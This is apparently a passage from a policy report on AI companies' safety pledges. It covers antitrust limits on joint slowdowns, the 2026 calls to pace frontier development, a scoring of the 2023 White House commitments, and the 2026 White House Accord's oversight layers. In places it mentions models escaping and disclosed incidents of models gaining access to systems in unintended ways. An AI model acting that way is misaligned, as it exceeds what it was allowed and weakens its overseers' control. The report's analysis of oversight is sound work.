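A leader can also offer a laggard something in return for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, since the leader can stop sharing if the laggard breaks the agreement. But when being first is worth a great deal, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the two lies within a certain range.

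### Antitrust law

Companies that agree to slow AI development may be breaking the law. US antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements that limit output. A joint promise to train fewer models or release them later could look like such an agreement. Good intentions would be a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger.

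Rivals that coordinate on safety risk being sued. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports on an antitrust case claiming that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. Doing the same thing as a rival is not in itself illegal, so the plaintiffs would have to show that the companies had agreed. A clearer and more binding joint promise would therefore be better evidence against the companies that made it.

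Companies can coordinate in ways that carry less legal risk. Each company can announce its own policy without consulting the others, although it then can't count on them to follow. Companies can jointly ask the government for a law, and American courts generally protect such requests as political activity. They can also agree on how to test models while each decides separately what to release. European law is somewhat more flexible. The European Commission once allowed washing-machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient machines, because the agreement would benefit consumers and the environment.

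A law requiring every company to slow down would largely solve the antitrust problem, since companies obeying it would not be making a private agreement. Congress could also exempt specified safety agreements. The exemption would have to be narrow, because companies that can legally agree to delay a model might also be able to keep its price high.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

Several calls for a joint slowdown appeared in 2026, including Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, and an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman agreed with Amodei, and Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, supported the general direction.

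Huamani and Chan (2026) pointed out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that any leading company could slow its own work at any time, but that the proposals depended on companies acting together and, to some extent, on regulation. Competition, profits and President Trump's opposition were obstacles. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public, though OpenAI said it would not do so that year while it worked on safety.

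The companies repeated their calls on November 30. In the second part of his essay, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was not caused by any particular incident and would give the company time to improve the model's security and alignment. Anthropic would extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Smaller-scale research continued. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' capabilities to areas such as security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were following.

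Anthropic also stopped using each new frontier model to research more capable successors during the model's first 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, so that people can study a model before using it to build the next one. He also asked for risk assessments, independent tests and government power to block dangerous training or releases.

Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports the other companies' positions. The right-hand column below shows what each company has committed to do about its pace, as distinct from what it has proposed.

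| Company | What its leaders called for | What it has undertaken |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Legal limits on pace, including a 60- to 90-day wait | The six-week delay and the 14-day rule, both of which it can change |
| OpenAI | Shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with proof of safeguards at each step | To keep its own September pause until it was confident in new safeguards; the shared limits are a proposal |
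| Google DeepMind | A global pact to keep humans in control of AI, first proposed by the British prime minister | Nothing specific |
| Microsoft | Regulation | Nothing specific |

Rivals cannot enforce any of these commitments. Ya Libnan notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws or real enforcement.

Google seems to have kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay, says the company released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. A company can release models often and still test them well, so this doesn't prove that Google was careless. But anyone at Anthropic who hoped a delay would persuade Google to slow down had little evidence that it would.

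### How much the six-week delay shows

Six weeks is a considerable sacrifice if Amodei is right that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, Anthropic is giving up part of its lead for safety.

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders saw neither the original start date nor the work that was supposed to begin then. Anthropic decides when its security is good enough, and its existing products continued to earn money. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share offering documents. Tech Trenches accepts that something probably was delayed, because a false statement in those documents could have legal consequences. METR's staff inside Anthropic might be able to confirm the dates, which would answer much of this objection.

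WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Funds that track a major share index also had to buy the stock at the close, so it is hard to say how much of the rise came from the essay. If investors do reward caution, a careful company loses less by acting alone, but careless companies also have more reason to imitate it.

Amodei hopes that competition can spread good practices without an agreement. When a responsible practice draws recruits to Anthropic, he says, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in adopting it. In the two-developer example, this could lower the careless company's payoff from 12 to below 10, so that reassurance would be enough. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low. He argues that Anthropic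 also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence by racing towards it itself.

### The case against slowing down

The most common objection is that China would catch up. Amodei shares this concern and considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. He says American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If each generation of American models had to wait 60 to 90 days and Chinese developers did not slow down, that lead could disappear after two to six generations. The loss would probably be smaller, since people and older models could keep working during each wait. A slowdown that made American models harder to steal might also preserve some of the lead.

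David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would benefit the companies they are supposed to control. Large companies can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, but a business that builds many small custom models cannot. A $5 million audit that would be trivial for Anthropic would ruin a start-up with $10 million in the bank. Congress could reduce this problem by applying the rules only to models above a certain level of capability. But Ya Libnan notes that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and modify.

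Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, would still object to rules that exempted small companies. In Freedom Bunker, he argues that rules aimed only at the leading developers would let those developers write them and keep others out. He also complains that Amodei devotes pages to controlling AI but none to controlling the officials who could shut it down.

Delay also harms people who would have benefited from better medicines or cheaper services. The argument against delay is strongest when the danger is low, as in Han and colleagues' model. For frontier AI, its strength depends on how likely a disaster is and whether the extra time would prevent it. A company that waited six weeks and then trained the same model with the same safeguards would have delayed the benefits without making the model safer.

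### The United States and China

An agreement among companies would not be enough to restrain Chinese developers, because the Chinese government could tell them to continue. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The two governments had agreed only to talk, not to limit what either of them builds.

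The incident channel could still be useful. A government that hears about an escaped model from its rival is less likely to mistake the escape for an attack, and talking about accidents need not reveal how close each side is to a decisive advantage. Promises about pace would be harder to make credible. If the United States agreed to wait 90 days on the condition that China did the same, both governments would have to agree on which models the wait covered, and someone would have to check that neither side's developers were secretly using those models.

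## Judging a commitment by its record

Once a promise has been in force for a year or two, outsiders can compare it with what the developer did. The comparison is hard because most pledges are broadly worded and much of the relevant conduct happens in private.

### Turning a pledge into a score

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined them that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored how well all 16 companies had kept their commitments.

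The researchers first had to decide what would count as keeping the pledge. One commitment includes "protecting children", which no particular act clearly satisfies or breaks. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items taken from the pledge's wording and wrote down what would earn a point for each. For the item on "empowering trust and safety teams", a company had to name such a team publicly and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

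The researchers accepted as evidence only what a company had itself published by December 31, 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They thought this was fairer because each company could then control its own score. If they found no document supporting an item, the company got zero for it.

Two of the researchers independently graded each of the 480 company-item pairs, with a source and a quotation for each grade. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team discussed the rest. Two people grading at random would have agreed about half the time, so the scores still involve a good deal of judgement. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording in the pledge.

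### How 16 companies scored

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off date, came last with 13%.

| Commitment | Items | Average | What lay behind the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made sound and images | 4 | 92% | Eight companies made no such models and got full marks anyway |
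| Report publicly on models | 7 | 64% | Every company described what its models could do |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered trust and safety teams |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share it privately with the government |
| Attack their own models to find flaws (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk in the pledge |
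| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights from theft | 3 | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The paper also gives the average in the last row, for protecting weights, as 23%. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which has zero in one place and full marks in another. If Palantir deserves full marks, ten companies scored zero instead of eleven. The commitment still has the lowest average, and the mistake changes the overall average by less than one percentage point.

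The scoring rules affect the overall average more. It falls from 53% to 47% without the four items on labelling, and to 49% if each commitment counts equally instead of each item. The same four companies stay at the top either way, so their ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages. But under both rules, a point for supporting education and training counts as much as a point for catching employees who might steal a model.

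A high score also doesn't show that the pledge changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%. The second group had slightly less time to publish evidence, but the researchers suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the pledge better. Measuring the pledge's effect would require knowing what the companies did before they signed and how comparable companies that didn't sign behaved.

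In July 2023 the signatories limited most of the pledge's terms to models more powerful than any yet released. On a strict reading, a company that never overtook the leaders might have had almost nothing to do. The September version instead covered models more powerful than each company's own best model. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring each company's flagship model, which seems closer to what the public thought the companies had promised.

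### Why the score also measures openness

Suppose one company does 80% of what it promised and publishes evidence for three-quarters of that, while another does only 60% but publishes evidence for all of it. Both score 60%, but the first could raise its score to 80% by publishing evidence for the rest of what it did, without doing anything more for safety.

The more likely an honest company would be to publish a document, the more strongly its absence suggests a broken promise. In the table, which uses invented figures, 70% of companies keep their promise on each item, and the rest publish nothing.

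| Item | Share of promise-keepers that publish evidence | Chance that a silent company keeps its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for people who report flaws | 95% | 10% |
| Safety tests before release | 60% | 48% |
| Defences against theft by employees | 20% | 65% |

A reward won't attract reports if nobody has heard of it, so a company that doesn't mention one probably doesn't offer one. But describing defences in detail can help a thief, so the very low score for protecting weights may partly reflect sensible secrecy, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They add that at least one company published evidence for each of the three security items, so the others could probably say more without putting their models at risk.

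A scorer could avoid guessing by giving a range. If a company has shown that it met 15 of 30 items and broke three, and has published nothing about the other 12, it has kept between 50% and 90% of its promise. Readers can see from the width of the range how much they don't know, and a company that dislikes the lower figure can publish more.

Relying on companies' own documents can also make them look better than they are. A company that publishes a good security policy gets the points even if it ignores the policy. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps when a company's other actions worked against those steps. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Journalists and former employees are often the ones who reveal that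 a company broke its word, but the rules of evidence excluded both.

### Other scorecards, and what companies reply

For *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection answered. The magazine rated their testing "good" because all six described attacking their own models to find flaws. The same six averaged 67% on testing under Wang and colleagues' stricter standard. Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine that the companies were "essentially writing the exam by which they are evaluated".

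The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index that doesn't depend on what companies have promised. A panel of experts grades developers on public information and on answers to a questionnaire, which lets companies explain gaps in what they have published. In the December 2025 edition, no company scored above a C+ overall or above a D for its plans to keep control of very powerful AI.

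A simple first test of the Seoul commitments is whether each signatory published a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, as promised. By METR's count, twelve developers had published one by the end of 2025, including ten of the sixteen that signed in Seoul. The table below compares the results for five developers.

| Developer | 2023 White House commitments | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | Published a framework by then |
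|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C+ | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | Yes |
| Google | 77% | C | Yes |
| Meta | 67% | D | Yes |
| xAI | Did not sign | D | Yes |

The two graded assessments both rank OpenAI, Anthropic and Google above Meta, but they differ on how good any of the companies are. Wang and colleagues asked whether companies had shown that they were doing what they promised, while the Index panel asked whether they were doing enough. Meta can therefore do fairly well by the first standard and badly by the second, since a company with modest promises could keep all of them and still deserve a D from the panel.

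The last column shows little difference between the five companies. It omits that xAI published only a draft for the Paris summit and missed its own deadline for the final version by about three months. It also doesn't show whether a company later weakened its framework, as many did.

Companies often accept the facts but dispute the standard. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information because it published material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave points only for sharing that went beyond publication. Salesforce cited a scheme that rewarded people for finding security flaws, but did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems. After the Index's July 2025 edition, Google DeepMind objected that its safety work went well beyond what the Index captured. That is quite possible, because the graders have to rely heavily on public sources.

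In August 2025, sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. The company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March as an experimental model and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous checks. The Seoul text set no deadline for such a document, so the two sides could dispute whether Google had broken its commitments even if they agreed on the dates.

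### The White House Accord

Wang and colleagues had to write their scoring criteria for the 2023 pledge after the fact. Outsiders can do better with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026, by writing the criteria before its deadlines pass. As of early December, none had passed.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the one-page accord, which sets out four layers of control but no dates. Officials and the six companies set some dates on December 3. CNA (2026) carried a Reuters summary of the White House statement, and *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the statement at greater length.

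| Layer | What the company is supposed to do | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and how they behave, especially around cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensure that they don't break into other systems | Announce a roadmap and timeline by December 31, 2026; have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | Form the team by December 31 |
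| External auditor or evaluator | Independently assess whether the controls work | Hire one by December 31 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the internal team and the auditor, and ensure that the company fixes problems | "Aim to" hold a meeting by January 31 to review compliance |

These dates make it easier to catch a company doing nothing. But the companies only have to announce a plan for the controls by December 31, and the published milestones include no deadline for getting the controls working or for the auditor's report. The auditor may also arrive a month before there are any standards to audit against. A company could meet every milestone with most of its controls planned but not yet in place.

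### Who would notice a breach, and what it would cost

None of the four layers requires a company to publish what its auditor finds. The reports go to the board committee, so a damning one could stay inside the company. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has announced its roadmap, but they will probably learn about the other milestones only if the company chooses to tell them.

Suppose a company publishes its roadmap and names its auditor, but says nothing about its internal team, its standards or its board committee. It has shown that it met two of the five milestones, but it may have met all five. If all six companies do the same, outsiders will learn little about how seriously any of them takes the accord.

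Even public compliance may be weak evidence that the commitment changed a company's behavior. According to KIOS's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies were already taking some of the accord's measures or had promised to. Anthropic and OpenAI have admitted outside evaluators before, so they could probably meet the milestone for outside evaluation without changing anything. A serious audit at xAI would be stronger evidence.

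A company that missed a deadline would face very little direct penalty. The accord states no consequences for noncompliance, according to *As public fears of AI grow, Trump digs in on voluntary safeguards* (Rozen and Alper, Reuters, 2026). Trump argued that the industry "automatically" has regulation from the Justice Department and the FBI, according to *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (AP, 2026). Those agencies can prosecute crimes, but failing to hire an auditor isn't a crime.

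David Sacks had earlier pointed to another penalty. In posts quoted in The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he told Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI companies face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. This liability gives them a reason to build controls that work, whether or not they have promised to. But a court can award damages only after someone is harmed, so a company that neglects its controls pays nothing if no harm results.

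The administration could still shame a company that misses a deadline, and executives who want its goodwill might care. Some of them have political influence too. Cyprus Mail's *Trump, tech giants agree voluntary AI safety standards* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who signed the accord, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. Outsiders have reason to want a more independent enforcer, although the donation doesn't prove that the administration would protect OpenAI.

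### Who checks, and who can change the terms

Trump said at the signing that he might set up a board of about ten people to police AI safety. In October he created a "Super Intelligence Force" led by four senior officials. According to a law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the force will coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. Neither task involves inspecting the companies.

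For now, auditors chosen by the companies do most of the checking. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, objects that the accord doesn't define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), *Schellman CEO*, describes a firm that helps design a developer's controls and then reports favourably on them. She also warns that an auditor may agree to a scope so narrow that its report leaves out the main risks, while customers take the report as approval of the whole system.

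Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, so it would benefit if the companies adopted the qualifications she recommends. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, argues in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both firms would gain from rules that kept out cheaper rivals, but Arthur Andersen's failure at Enron suggests that they are right about the danger of careless auditing.

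The companies wouldn't have to invent all the rules themselves. Crowell & Moring notes that new California laws set up a process for validating AI auditors. The companies could agree to hire only auditors who had passed it and to publish the scope of each audit.

They also have considerable control over what the accord will mean. Each company writes its own minimum standards, and the six have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared ones. Kumari's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) quotes Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, complaining that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety".

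Shared standards would make the companies easier to compare, but Crowell & Moring warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns. The companies and the White House also set the December milestones in a meeting and could presumably postpone them in another, whereas changing a law would at least require a public vote.

### What would count as failure

Missing a deadline would be an obvious failure, except for the board meeting, which the companies only "aim" to hold. The implications of another escaped model are less clear. The first layer calls on companies to "ensure" that their models don't hack or gain access to systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents of roughly this kind, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

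If a model escapes in February, the company can say that it promised controls, and that no control is perfect. Critics can point to the word "ensure". One way to avoid that argument is to fix the rules before anything happens. An outsider might count it as a failure if a company

- misses a milestone and gives no public explanation within 30 days
- learns of a serious problem from its auditor and hasn't fixed it 90 days later
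- has an incident that its controls didn't detect, or that it detected and kept from the public for more than 30 days.

These periods are only illustrations. Under such rules, a company whose controls caught an escape quickly would pass, so it would have less reason to hide the escape. But outsiders couldn't apply the 90-day rule without knowing what the auditor had found and when, and the accord doesn't entitle them to that information.

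### The case for the accord and the case against it

Trump says that he will never stifle the technology and that the companies understand they have to police themselves. On that view, the accord gives the public some protection without slowing American developers. NDTV Profit's *'Incredible Benefits' To 'Real Risks'* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta defended the accord as "a start" that the whole industry could accept. Amodei said that the companies could win safely by working together and with the president, but that how to address the risks was still under discussion.

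The accord also marks a change in the administration's position. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, Bloomberg, 2026) reports that officials had distrusted outside evaluators because many had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. Sacks had dismissed their assessments as "pseudoscience". A developer that admits evaluators can now cite the president's signature on the accord, which could help if officials become hostile to evaluators again.

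Voluntary promises can also start quickly. A company can hire an auditor in weeks, whereas Congress was still considering the FRONTIER Act in the autumn. The accord says it may make sense to turn the four layers into law "over time". A year of trying them out could show legislators which parts work, though they would learn much less if the results stayed private.

Critics doubt that companies under pressure to compete will check themselves properly. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", according to *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026), from the progressive news site Common Dreams. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, quoted by KIOS, said that only strong liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. He said the race was driving developers to make unsafe decisions and the American people were bearing the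 costs. Nothing in the accord would shift those costs to the developers.

The public seems closer to the critics. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken shortly before the signing, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. The companies could ease some of that worry without waiting for Congress. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report six months after making a pledge, stating what they did about each commitment. For the accord, that report would be due at the end of March 2027.
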